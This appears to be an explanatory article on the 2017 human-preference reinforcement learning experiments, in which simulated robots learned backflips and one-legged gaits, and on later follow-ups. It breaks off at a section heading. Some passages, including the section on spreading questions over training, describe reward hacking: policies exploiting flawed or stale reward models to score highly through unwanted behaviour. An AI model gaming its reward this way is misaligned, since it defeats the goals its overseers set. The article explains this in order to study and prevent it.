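# Simulated backflips and gaits learned from human comparisons: the 2017 experiments and what they show about judging and demonstrating

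## Three ways to tell a simulated robot what to do

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a way to train simulated robots using human judgments. A person watches two clips of a robot moving, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. After about 900 of these choices, a one-legged robot was doing backflips. The researchers trained it without the two usual ways of telling a robot what to do, which are giving it a formula for the task and giving it a recording to copy.

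The underlying training method is reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error. At every step the learning system receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its situation, and sends back an action. The network that turns observations into actions is called the policy. A reward function, which somebody has to supply, assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total over time as large as possible. Only the reward function specifies the goal, so the same body with the same training will learn to do something else if the reward function is replaced.

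### The Hopper and the Half-Cheetah

The one-legged robot is the Hopper, which exists only inside MuJoCo, a program that simulates physics. It is one of the practice tasks in Gym, a collection that OpenAI released for testing RL methods. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a page in the documentation for Gym's successor, Gymnasium, describes a body with four parts (torso, thigh, leg and foot) connected in a chain by three hinges, each with a motor. The robot moves in only two dimensions, so it can travel forward and backward, rise, fall and turn head over heels, but it cannot topple sideways.

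An action for the Hopper is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at its three hinges. An observation is eleven numbers. Five give the height and tilt of the torso and the angles of the hinges. The other six give how fast the torso is moving forward, moving up and rotating, and how fast each hinge is turning. The observation does not include the robot's distance along the track.

The Hopper's usual task is to hop to the right, and the usual reward function for one step is

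reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

where the 1 is a bonus for staying upright and the last term discourages violent effort. A Hopper moving right at two metres per second with all three motors at half strength collects 1 + 2 − 0.00075 for that step, so very nearly 3. A full attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each. A Hopper that merely kept its balance on the spot would collect about 1,000 points by the end without going anywhere.

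An episode also ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, because the Hopper then counts as fallen. A backflip takes the torso through a full turn, so under the ordinary rules it would end almost as soon as it began. Christiano and his co-authors removed these early endings from all their robot tasks. They explain in the preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that ending an episode when the robot falls gives the learner information about the task even when it can't see the reward.

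The other robot is the Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional running animal with one back leg and one front leg. It has nine body parts and eight joints, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, but only six of the joints have motors: the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. An observation is seventeen numbers, eight for position and nine for velocity. The usual reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, and episodes never end early. The reward has no term for posture, so a Half-Cheetah sliding on its back scores the same as one running on its feet with equal speed and effort.

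### What each way asks of the person

Writing a reward function requires someone who can express the goal as arithmetic on the robot's sensor readings. This is easy for hopping forward, since forward speed is one of the readings. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear what the arithmetic would be. People can use a simple formula that roughly captures the goal, but a policy trained on it may score well by doing something nobody wanted, which is usually called reward hacking.

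Sometimes the difficulty is choosing a single number. A reward function for medical treatment, for example, has to assign a number to a patient's death. Any choice is fairly arbitrary, and the only way to find out how it affects the treatment policy is to try it. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) uses this example, which comes from earlier work.

A person who demonstrates the behavior doesn't have to write a reward function. There are two main ways to use a demonstration. In imitation learning, the system copies what the demonstrator did. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would explain what the demonstrator did. A common version of the inverse method looks for a reward function that scores the demonstration higher than everything the learner has produced so far, then trains a new policy on that function. It then repeats both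 steps, including the new policy's behavior in the comparison.

Either way, somebody has to be able to produce the behavior, or something near it. This is awkward with the Hopper, because a person working its motors directly would have to supply three torques 125 times a second, and nobody has practice at moving a body with one leg and no arms. The Half-Cheetah would need six torques 20 times a second. Christiano and colleagues give this difficulty as their main reason for looking beyond demonstrations. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but cannot necessarily demonstrate it, and their example is a robot with many degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a non-human shape. This reason applies much less to a robot built like a person, whose movements a person can act out.

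When a person teaches by judging, the robot produces the movements and the person compares them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post released with the paper, explains how this works. The robot starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person sees two clips of its behavior and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to the answers so far, trains the policy on it, and shows the person new clips. The post describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

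Picking a clip requires a clear idea of the goal, but no programming and no skill at moving robots. When the judge is not the person who wants the behavior, somebody has to put the goal into words. The preprint reproduces the instructions for the ordinary hopping task, which told hired judges to prefer the clip in which the middle of the robot moves further right or, if the two are about equal, the one in which it is higher. These instructions are close to a reward function written in English. A backflip could also be described in a few words, but the formula for rewarding it would be long.

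Akrour and colleagues order the options by how much expertise they require. Assigning a reward to every situation requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's own attempt, and ranking two attempts. The less the person supplies, the more the robot has to work out for itself. A demonstration contains a whole solution, while a comparison carries about one bit of information, better or worse. Some comparisons are also more useful than others. Early on, every attempt is bad and the person may see nothing to choose between. Near the end, the attempts are all good and the differences are small, so mistakes become likely. Akrour and colleagues worried that users who get poor results for their effort will start answering carelessly, which makes the results worse.

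Having a person act as the reward function, scoring each moment of the robot's behavior, would also take too much time. Modern RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. The 2017 method instead uses a reward model, a network that learns from a limited number of comparisons to predict how good a moment of behavior is, and then does the scoring in the person's place.

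### Earlier work on judging

Both the argument for judging and the basic procedure predate 2017. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli argued in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that an expert may recognize good or nearly good behavior in a complex robot without being able to demonstrate it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag made the case in *APRIL* (2012) using swarm robotics, where the goal belongs to the swarm as a whole. The expert can hardly say what reward a single robot should get, or show it what to do, but can still tell a better attempt from a worse one.

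In the APRIL procedure, the robot shows one complete attempt at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best attempt so far. The system describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of typical situations. It learns a weight for each situation, values an attempt by the weighted sum of these shares, and then looks for the next policy worth showing. Akrour and colleagues tried this on two small problems: the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, and a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose over twelve months. In both, the comparisons came from a fixed rule rather than a human expert. For the cancer task, the rule preferred whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumor size and toxicity.

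They also ran inverse reinforcement learning on the same problems, giving it one expert run to learn from. It found the best policy in the second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average on the car task. APRIL needed about fifteen rounds to catch up on each. So learning from a good demonstration was faster when one was available, at least on problems this small. The case for judging was that it could be used when there was no good demonstration, and that it required only a couple of dozen yes-or-no answers.

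*Programming by Feedback*, from 2014, extended the approach and allowed for judges who make mistakes. On average, the system needed two answers to learn to balance a pole on a cart and fifteen to keep a simulated bicycle upright. A Nao, a real humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand in ten answers, or in twenty-four when the task had more possible states. Akrour and colleagues also used a small grid world with a simulated judge to vary how reliable the system assumed the judge to be. Oddly, the judge made more errors when the system underestimated its reliability, because the system learned more slowly and kept showing poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart.

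Wilson's group introduced short clips because they thought assessing whole runs was too much to ask of an expert. They showed the expert pairs of clips, each ten steps long in most tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the bicycle task. Both clips in a pair began from the same state, which made the comparison fair but required a simulator that could start from any chosen state. The expert was again a program. It favored, with some random error, the clip that looked more like the behavior of a good policy the researchers had designed by hand.

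Real people had trained learning systems too. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person watches the system act and signals approval or disapproval. The system learns a reward function from those signals, much as the 2017 system did from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues point to two differences besides the ratings: TAMER's trainer has to watch live, and a good policy for its tasks takes orders of magnitude less time to learn.

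The 2017 researchers claim scale as their own contribution. They used deep networks instead of weighted sums for both the policy and the reward model, and their tasks were harder than any that people had taught by feedback before. They followed Akrour's procedure in outline and Wilson's way of asking for comparisons, but dropped the requirement that two clips start from the same state. Most of the people who answered on the benchmark tasks were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Wilson's group had already used short clips, but Akrour's had not, and the change saved a good deal of time. According to the preprint, the researchers gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human effort.

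That preprint slightly overstates two contrasts with Akrour's work. It describes Akrour's features as hand-coded. That fits the 2014 pole-balancing test, but APRIL formed its typical situations automatically by grouping the robot's sensor and motor readings. The preprint also contrasts Akrour's "four degrees of freedom" with "dozens" in the new physics tasks. The four seem to be the numbers that describe the bicycle's state, two angles and their rates of change. By that count the Hopper has eleven and the Half-Cheetah seventeen, which is clearly more than the bicycle but not dozens. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues wrote only of "much more complex domains and behaviors".

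## How the 2017 method turns comparisons into behavior

The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at the same time. The first lets the robot act in the simulator and trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The second cuts clips from recordings of the robot's movement and sends them in pairs to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to all the answers so far and sends each new version to the first process.

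The processes run in parallel. While the person takes a few seconds to compare a pair of clips, the policy keeps training on the current reward model, so the robot may already move differently by the time the answer arrives.

The training process uses ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward comes from a new source. For the robots it runs trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which repeatedly changes the policy as much as it can toward higher reward, within a limit on how different the new policy's actions may be from the old one's. According to OpenAI's teaching page on the method, *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the limit is needed because a small change to a network's internal numbers can change its behavior a great deal, and a single bad step can ruin a working policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in their paper *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, had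 already used the method to teach simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Christiano's group kept the settings that worked for such tasks, except for one related to exploration.

### From answers to rewards

The person can give one of four answers: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The written instructions told hired judges to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clip. The system stores a choice as (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which clip won, and a tie as (½, ½). It throws out pairs the person couldn't compare. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

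An answer is about a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every step. To connect the two, the system adds up the rewards that the model predicts for all the steps in a clip. Call the totals for clips A and B R(A) and R(B). The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The preprint compares this to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 1.0 between two clips would be about 174 points.

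Suppose the reward model's totals are 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. Since exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, the formula gives a probability of 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.731, that a person will prefer A.

The researchers did not use this number as it stands. According to the formula, a person facing a huge difference between two clips would practically never choose the worse one. Real judges make some mistakes however easy the question is, so the system assumes that 10% of answers are random, with each clip equally likely to win. The corrected probability is

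0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708

The correction keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Even if the formula gives A a probability of 1, the corrected value is only 0.9 + 0.05. Assuming that 10% of answers are random therefore means assuming a 5% error rate on the easiest questions, because half of the random answers pick the better clip by luck.

To fit the reward model, the system needs a measure of how badly its predictions match the answers. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

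loss = −[μ(A) × ln P(A over B) + μ(B) × ln P(B over A)]

where μ(A) and μ(B) are the two stored numbers, such as 1 and 0. When the person chose one of the clips, this comes down to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model had given to that choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.35 if the person picks A and 1.23 if the person picks B. The system adjusts the network to make the sum of these losses over all stored comparisons as small as possible. An answer for B pushes B's total up and A's total down. An answer for A pushes them a little further apart, and a tie pulls them together.

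The following table gives the same calculation for other gaps, with the clip that has the higher total as the expected winner.

| Gap between totals | Probability from the formula | After the 10% correction | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees | Loss on disagreement without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
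| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.10 | 2.38 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 10.00 |

The correction makes little difference when the gap is small and a lot when it is large. Without it, one wrong key press on an obvious pair would produce a loss of 10 and strongly affect the whole model. With it, the loss levels off at about 3. Because the loss is almost flat there, small changes to the totals hardly reduce it, so the answer has little effect on the fit. The drawback is that if the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair, a correct answer about that pair also has almost no effect.

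Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards. If the model added 5 to its reward for every step, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount and every predicted probability would stay the same. So the answers can show that one moment is better than another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms. The zero point doesn't affect which policy is best either, as long as all episodes have the same length, which they did after the researchers removed the early endings. The system shifts the rewards to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1, so that their size stays steady from one version of the model to the next.

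### What a total can and cannot express

The reward model has to infer which steps made a clip better from comparisons of whole clips. If a 60-step clip wins with a total reward that is 1.0 higher, the average difference per step is only about 0.017, and many ways of distributing the 1.0 across the steps would fit that single answer. The model has to learn a rule for rewarding single steps that fits hundreds of answers. If the Hopper rolls backward in most of the winning clips and not in the losing ones, a higher reward for rolling backward will fit the answers well.

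This kind of model scores each step separately and adds up the results, so two clips containing the same moments in a different order get the same total. Christiano and colleagues also give every step in a clip equal weight, which they say could be read as assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens. They note that unequal weights would also have been reasonable.

Scoring each moment by itself is probably not much of a restriction for a single backflip, since the numbers for one moment already show whether the robot is in the air and rotating backward. It becomes a restriction when the goal involves counting. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes an attempt to teach the Hopper two backflips in each jump, using 300 human answers. The Hopper learned this with a reward model that took earlier steps into account, but not with one that scored each moment by itself.

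### Video for the person, numbers for the model

The person watches a video of the movement, while the reward model receives only the simulator's exact record of the robot's state at each step and the action the policy took. For the Hopper, as the Farama Foundation describes it, that input is fourteen numbers per step, made up of eleven positions and velocities and three torques.

The reward model can be very small because the simulator supplies the angles and speeds directly. The model doesn't have to learn what a leg looks like or compute speed from successive images. It has two layers of 64 units each, followed by one output, the predicted reward. With fourteen inputs, a plain network of this shape has about 5,200 adjustable weights.

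Most of what the judge can see corresponds to something in the numbers the reward model receives. In ordinary hopping, for instance, judges mainly looked at which robot had moved further right. The reward model doesn't receive the Hopper's position, but the robot's forward speed summed over a clip is proportional to the distance covered. A model that rewards forward speed at each step can therefore reproduce this judgment quite closely.

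The torques are the main exception, because a person can't see them directly. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the usual penalty for large torques, which didn't represent anything people would express by comparing videos. The reward model still receives the action as an input, so in principle it could reward a pattern of torques that only happened to accompany the preferred clips. The judge could notice this only through its effect on the movement.

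The researchers acknowledge that a simpler reward model than a neural network would have been enough for the benchmark tasks, whose true rewards use nothing more complicated than squares and products of the measurements. They used a network so that the same set-up would work for goals without a simple formula. They then trained the backflip and the one-legged gait with the same settings as the benchmark tasks.

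### Choosing which clips to show

The clips in the robot tasks last 1.5 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives this as 15 to 60 simulated steps, depending on the task. In the current Gymnasium version of the Hopper, 1.5 seconds is about 188 steps, so the 2017 Hopper either ran with longer steps or was shown in slow motion.

The researchers chose a clip length that balanced the time each answer took against how much it helped. People needed a while just to understand very short clips, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. Longer clips were more helpful per answer but less helpful per frame of video. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which the time still grew in proportion to length, so that judges didn't spend most of their effort working out what was happening. Contractors took three to five seconds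 per answer on average.

The system trains three reward models and uses their disagreements to find pairs of clips worth asking people about. The models have the same design but learn from different selections of the answers. With 900 stored comparisons, for example, each model learns from 900 random draws, in which the same comparison can come up more than once. On average, each model's draws include about 570 different comparisons and miss the other 330 (37%). The system puts the three models' predictions on the same scale, then averages them to get the policy's reward.

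A network with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred comparisons, could easily fit every answer, mistakes included, and still predict new ones badly. To check for this, the system holds back 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) for each model and tests the model on them. It also penalizes large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons.

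For every pair the person sees, the system draws ten candidate pairs from the robot's recent behavior. Each reward model predicts the outcome for each candidate, and the system shows the pair on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning in one pair, and all three give it 50% in another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the system would show the first, because the person's answer will count against at least one model. The second pair may show two equally good movements, and then the answer would improve the models very little.

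Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation. Three models trained on overlapping answers can all make the same mistake, and then they agree on the pair that would have exposed it. Ideally the system would estimate how much each possible answer would improve the result and ask the most valuable question, but the researchers left this for later work. In their tests, choosing by disagreement made learning worse on some tasks.

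### Spreading the questions over the training

A quarter of all comparisons use clips from the untrained policy at the start. If the backflip run kept to this schedule, about 225 of its 900 answers were about random movement. Some of these clips are a little closer to a backflip than others, though none contains anything like a finished one, and the answers give the policy a rough initial direction.

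After that, the system asks questions at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames, or simulated steps, that the robot has completed. The rate falls to half its starting value after 2 million frames, to a quarter after 6 million and to a tenth after 18 million. This means that the system asks as many questions during the first 2 million frames as during the next 4 million, and as many again during the 8 million after those. With human judges the schedule was only approximate, because they didn't work at an even pace.

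Questions are frequent early on because the policy trains on the reward model from the start, and a bad model would reinforce the wrong behavior. The person has to keep answering questions later because, as the policy improves, the robot gets into situations that didn't occur in the earlier clips. For example, if a reward model has been trained only on clips of a Hopper on the ground, its score for being upside down in the air would be unreliable.

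Errors in the reward model do more harm than errors in most prediction models, because the policy is trained to find whatever scores highest. The robot may avoid a useful movement if the model scores it too low, and training steers the robot toward a mistake if the model scores it too high. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the same experiments, reports that the system was prone to this kind of reward hacking when human feedback stopped early in training. When feedback continues, the strange behavior appears in new clips, the person votes against it, and the next version of the reward model gives it a lower score.

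The person sees only a small part of what the robot does. According to OpenAI, the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The person compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which add up to 45 minutes of video, or at most about 1% of that experience. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1% for the method in general.

### Keeping the policy open to a changing reward

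TRPO normally works with a fixed reward function. Here the reward function changes whenever the system refits the reward model, so the researchers adjusted one setting, the entropy bonus, and no others.

During training, the policy assigns probabilities to a range of torques for each situation, and the robot's action is a random draw from that range. The robot discovers better movements through this random variation. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It usually falls during training because TRPO favors actions that have already earned reward. OpenAI warns that the policy can then get stuck with a mediocre solution because it no longer tries anything different.

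A changing reward makes this worse. Suppose the early reward model gives high scores for leaning backward, and the policy learns to do that. Later answers then train the reward model to give higher scores for leaving the ground. If the policy has almost stopped varying its actions, the robot may never jump, so training will have no successful jumps to reinforce.

An entropy bonus is a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Christiano and colleagues set it at 0.01 for every robot task except the swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, where they used 0.001. This setting depends on the fixed scale of the predicted rewards. If the rewards doubled while the bonus stayed the same, the bonus would count for half as much and the policy would settle on particular actions sooner.

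The changing reward also influenced the choice of TRPO, a policy gradient method. These methods improve a policy directly by making actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The researchers chose them because they had already worked in other projects where the reward changed during training. TRPO is also on-policy: each update uses experience from the latest policy, so the system doesn't depend on a large store of old movements with outdated scores.

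### The goal and the means

According to the published paper's abstract, the method "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". In the backflip experiment, the goal came from the person, whose 900 answers contained nothing about hinges or torques and only affected the reward model. The learning algorithm found the movements by trial and error, testing many small variations in the torques and keeping those that led to higher predicted reward.

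Training can also produce preparatory movements that get little reward by themselves. To jump, for example, the Hopper may first have to crouch, and a reward model that gives high scores to rotation in the air might give the crouch a low one. TRPO evaluates an action by adding later rewards to the immediate one, each multiplied by 0.995 for every step of delay, so a reward 100 steps in the future still counts for about 61% of its value. A crouch that leads to a good flip can therefore have a higher total than standing still, even if no judge has ever voted for crouching.

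This separation helps explain why a run failed. If the robot does something unwanted and the reward model scores it highly, the reward model has learned the wrong goal, and the remedy is more or better human comparisons. If the scores are also low, the goal may be fine and the policy hasn't found a way to reach it. More comparisons may do little in that case, but more training or exploration could help.

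In practice, though, the person also supplies part of the means. Early in training neither clip shows a backflip, so the person has to choose the one that looks more like the beginning of one. Leike and colleagues describe the task as picking the clip that best shows steps toward the goal. Someone who first favors any backward rotation, then rotation off the ground, then a landing on the foot leads the robot through stages, much as a coach would. The reward model turns these preferences into rewards for partial progress, which are much easier to learn from than a single reward for a complete flip.

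Trial and error limits what the person can ask for. The clips show only movements the robot has already made, so a judge, unlike a demonstrator, has to wait for the policy to produce a movement worth choosing.

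## The filmed backflip and one-legged gait, and later repetitions

Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons. They report that it could consistently flip backward, land upright and start the next flip. They also taught the Half-Cheetah to move forward while standing on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour.

Gym has no reward function for either movement. The researchers had first tried the method on standard tasks, where they could hide the true reward and use it afterward for scoring. But the purpose of asking people, as they saw it, was to teach behavior for which no reward function exists, and these two movements were their examples from robotics. (They had a third from Enduro, a driving game, in which the car learned to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.)

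The gait is probably harder to judge than the backflip. It combines two goals, moving forward and staying on one leg, and the judge may have to choose between a clip of fast running on both legs and a clip of slow progress on one. These choices determine how the reward model weights speed against posture. The researchers' published instructions cover only the benchmark tasks and the games, so nobody outside the team knows how the judge settled these cases.

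### The cost in time and footage

The remaining human time follows from the number of comparisons, the 1.5-second length of the clips, and the three to five seconds that hired judges took per answer on the benchmark tasks.

| | Hopper backflip | Half-Cheetah on one leg |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 900 | 800 |
| Reported human time | less than an hour | under an hour |
| Time at 3 to 5 seconds per answer | 45 to 75 minutes | 40 to 67 minutes |
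| Footage in all the pairs | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Simulated experience | about 70 hours | not reported |

The reported hour for the backflip is plausible. It requires an average of less than four seconds per answer, and four seconds is the middle of the contractors' range. The two clips appear side by side, so a judge who watches both at once has more than two seconds left to decide.

DeepMind's shorter figure is harder to believe for this task. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback was enough in some cases, and in the same sentence they gave backflips as an example of what people had taught the system. Giving 900 answers in 30 minutes would mean one every two seconds, barely longer than the clips. The figure more likely refers to the quickest benchmark task.

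The published figures for how much of the robot's behavior the judge saw also disagree. The abstract of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives "less than 1%". The backflip judge's share was about 1%, which is close enough, since the 70 hours is a round number and some clips may have appeared in more than one pair. The paper's conclusion, however, gives a roughly thousandfold reduction, which matches DeepMind's 0.1%. At 0.1%, the backflip judge would have seen about four minutes of footage, enough for 84 pairs. The reduction in this experiment was therefore about a hundredfold. The thousandfold figure may come from longer runs, but neither publication shows the calculation.

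The hour also includes only the time spent answering questions in the successful run, not any failed attempts or the work of building and tuning the system.

### What the videos establish

Christiano and colleagues planned two kinds of evaluation. Where a true reward existed, they would measure how much of it the robot collected. Where none existed, they would start from a goal in ordinary language, have a person judge how well the robot met it, and publish videos. For the backflip and the gait, which had no true reward, the evidence consists of the videos and the short descriptions in the paper. The researchers reported no success rate, such as the number of clean landings in a hundred attempts, no repeat training runs, and no ratings from people outside the team.

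A video is good evidence that the method can produce a backflip at all. Anyone who watches it can see, without having to trust a score, whether the robot goes over backward and lands on its foot, and an untrained Hopper does not do one flip after another by accident.

A video is much weaker evidence of reliability, which could mean either that the trained policy lands its flip every time or that a new training run, with a new set of 900 answers, would also end in a backflip. The paper uses the word "consistently" about the first but gives no count, and it doesn't address the second. The video would look the same whether the first attempt worked or the team filmed the best of several.

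### Who answered the questions

The paper's account of the new behaviors ends with the sentence, "These behaviors were trained using feedback from the authors." But DeepMind's post credits "feedback from a non-expert" and names the backflip as something taught this way. The paper's introduction similarly says that a small amount of feedback from "a non-expert human" is enough for both standard tasks and new behaviors "such as performing a backflip".

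These statements are compatible if "non-expert" means someone who isn't an expert in the task. The researchers were presumably not gymnasts, and none of them could have steered a Hopper through a flip by hand. But DeepMind's post also describes the method as letting people with no technical experience teach a learning system, and the backflip doesn't demonstrate that, because its judge was one of the system's designers.

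Knowing how the reward model works could help a judge. Someone who knows that it scores single moments and adds up the scores will see why to favor even a weak backward lean in the first hundred pairs. They will also know to keep their standard consistent and to press "can't tell" instead of guessing. A newcomer may do all this too, given good instructions. The contractors on the benchmark tasks were newcomers and taught the robots well, but they worked from written rules for goals like moving to the right as fast as possible.

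### RL-Teacher

OpenAI later released RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system, so that others could try to teach robots in the same way. It contains the reward model, several learning algorithms to combine it with, and a web page where a person compares clips. Apart from the learning algorithms, the system takes less than 1,000 lines of Python.

The notes accompanying the *rl-teacher* code show four robots doing new tricks next to the same robots after ordinary training. The Hopper does a backflip, the Half-Cheetah a tap dance, and the Walker, a two-legged relative of the Hopper, a ballet pose. The Reacher, a robot arm whose usual task is to bring its tip close to a target, does the opposite. Max Harms, who wrote much of the code, trained the Walker to do the ballet pose.

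The collection makes it less likely that the backflip was a lucky choice of goal, because the same software produced quite different movements on four bodies. The developers also used two learning algorithms, TRPO for three of the robots and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor, for the tap dance. The collection provides very little evidence of reliability. The developers acknowledge that "all videos are cherry-picked", and they list neither the number of comparisons behind each trick nor the number of attempts. Some of them had also worked on the original system, so this was not an independent repetition.

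### A reproduction without robots

Matthew Rahtz reimplemented the paper's method as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He tested it on a toy task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and on the Atari games Pong and Enduro. He did not try the Hopper or the Half-Cheetah, so his project can't confirm the backflip result. His account is useful here mainly because he reported the failures.

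He had expected the work to take three months, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing. For a couple of those months nothing would train because of an error in how his program rescaled images and rewards. The error was hard to find because the reward model still predicted the comparisons accurately, even though the policy learned nothing from it.

Near the end, Rahtz went back to the dot task, which he thought he had solved, and ran it three more times with the settings that had worked before. One run succeeded. He concluded that a reinforcement learning result needs several runs with different random starting points before anyone should trust it.

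His success rate doesn't apply to the Hopper, because he wrote his own program, used a different learning algorithm, and gave the reward model images instead of the exact measurements used in the robot experiments. But the rate does show how little one good run can prove. If a method works one time in three, a team that tries it five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to film.

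### A flip judged by crowd workers

Toloka's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* explains how to teach the Hopper to flip using the company's marketplace, where businesses pay many people small sums for short tasks. The judges were workers from outside the project, who saw two clips side by side and answered the question "Which clip shows better AI actions?" They had written instructions and could start only after getting at least 80% of a set of practice pairs right. The author recommends giving each pair to three to five workers and taking the majority's answer.

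The result is one video of one run, with no success rate. The tutorial is also a kind of advertisement, since Toloka earns money when people follow it. The 2017 experiment left open whether people who know nothing of the method can teach a flip from written instructions. The video suggests that a crowd can, at least once and with many answers.

The code is set to collect 9,000 comparisons, ten times the 2017 number. With three to five workers judging each pair, that would mean 27,000 to 45,000 answers. At the suggested price of one or two cents for a page of five pairs, they would cost $54 to $180, plus fees. Training lasts 12 million steps. If these are as long as the ordinary Hopper's steps, they add up to about 27 hours of simulated time, and the clips add up to about six hours. The workers would then have seen about a fifth of the robot's experience, compared with a hundredth for the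 2017 judge.

The tutorial includes no attempt with fewer answers, so these numbers don't show that a crowd needs ten times as many as a researcher. Its author also simplified the method by choosing pairs at random, and gave workers no way to report a tie. The code also has a small flaw. If most workers report that a video failed to load, the program records a vote for the clip on the right.

### A backflip from 50 answers

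The largest reported saving in human effort came four years after the original, in *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021). The researchers taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, a cart to swing a pole with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Each comparison showed two one-second clips, so the judge of the backflip saw 100 seconds of footage. At the 2017 pace, 50 answers take about three or four minutes. The researchers again did the judging themselves.

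The first change they made was to let the robot explore before anyone judged it. The 2017 schedule would have spent about 225 of the backflip's answers on random movement, more than four times the whole of PEBBLE's budget. A PEBBLE robot spends its first 10,000 steps collecting a reward for novelty, which is

novelty reward = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbor)

where the neighbors are the states that the robot has already visited. A Hopper lying on the ground in a familiar position has many close neighbors and gets a low reward. A Hopper in a position it has seldom been in gets a high one. By the time the person sees the first pair, the robot has a range of movements to show, and the answers can distinguish between them.

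The second change was to reuse old experience, which TRPO does not do. Lee and his co-authors switched to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a large store of past steps. They recalculated the scores on all of those steps after every update of the reward model, so that the scores reflected the newest answers.

PEBBLE also selects pairs differently, choosing those for which the predicted probability is closest to 50%, whether or not the separate reward models disagree with one another.

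Lee and colleagues tested how much each change contributed on a walking task for the four-legged robot, using 1,400 synthetic comparisons. They started from a version without the changes, then added the recalculated scores, and then the early exploration. Recalculating the old scores helped a great deal, and exploring first helped further. Choosing uncertain pairs was better than choosing at random on that task, but made no difference on two easier ones. They did not repeat these tests on the backflip, so it is unknown how much each change contributed to the reduction from 900 to 50.

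The two numbers are also not strictly comparable. Lee's group took its movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, whose Hopper is different from Gym's. They describe the result as a backflip, while the 2017 robot did a sequence of backflips and landed upright each time. They also did not report trying to teach the flip with 50 answers using the older method, so the 2017 system may have needed fewer than 900.

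Fifty choices between two clips carry at most 50 bits, about as much as six characters of ordinary computer text, which is too little to describe a backflip. The answers only had to pick out one kind of movement from those the robot could find by itself, and the physics and the learning algorithm supplied the rest. Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the Hopper would not have tumbled over anyway, even though the early training rewards unusual positions. They trained the same robots to do variations of a task, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction, and the robots did the variations that the answers favored.

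The researchers also ran a near-reverse of the 2017 gait experiment. A Walker trained on its benchmark's written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. The researchers then used 200 human comparisons to teach it to walk on both.

### Comparing groups of clips

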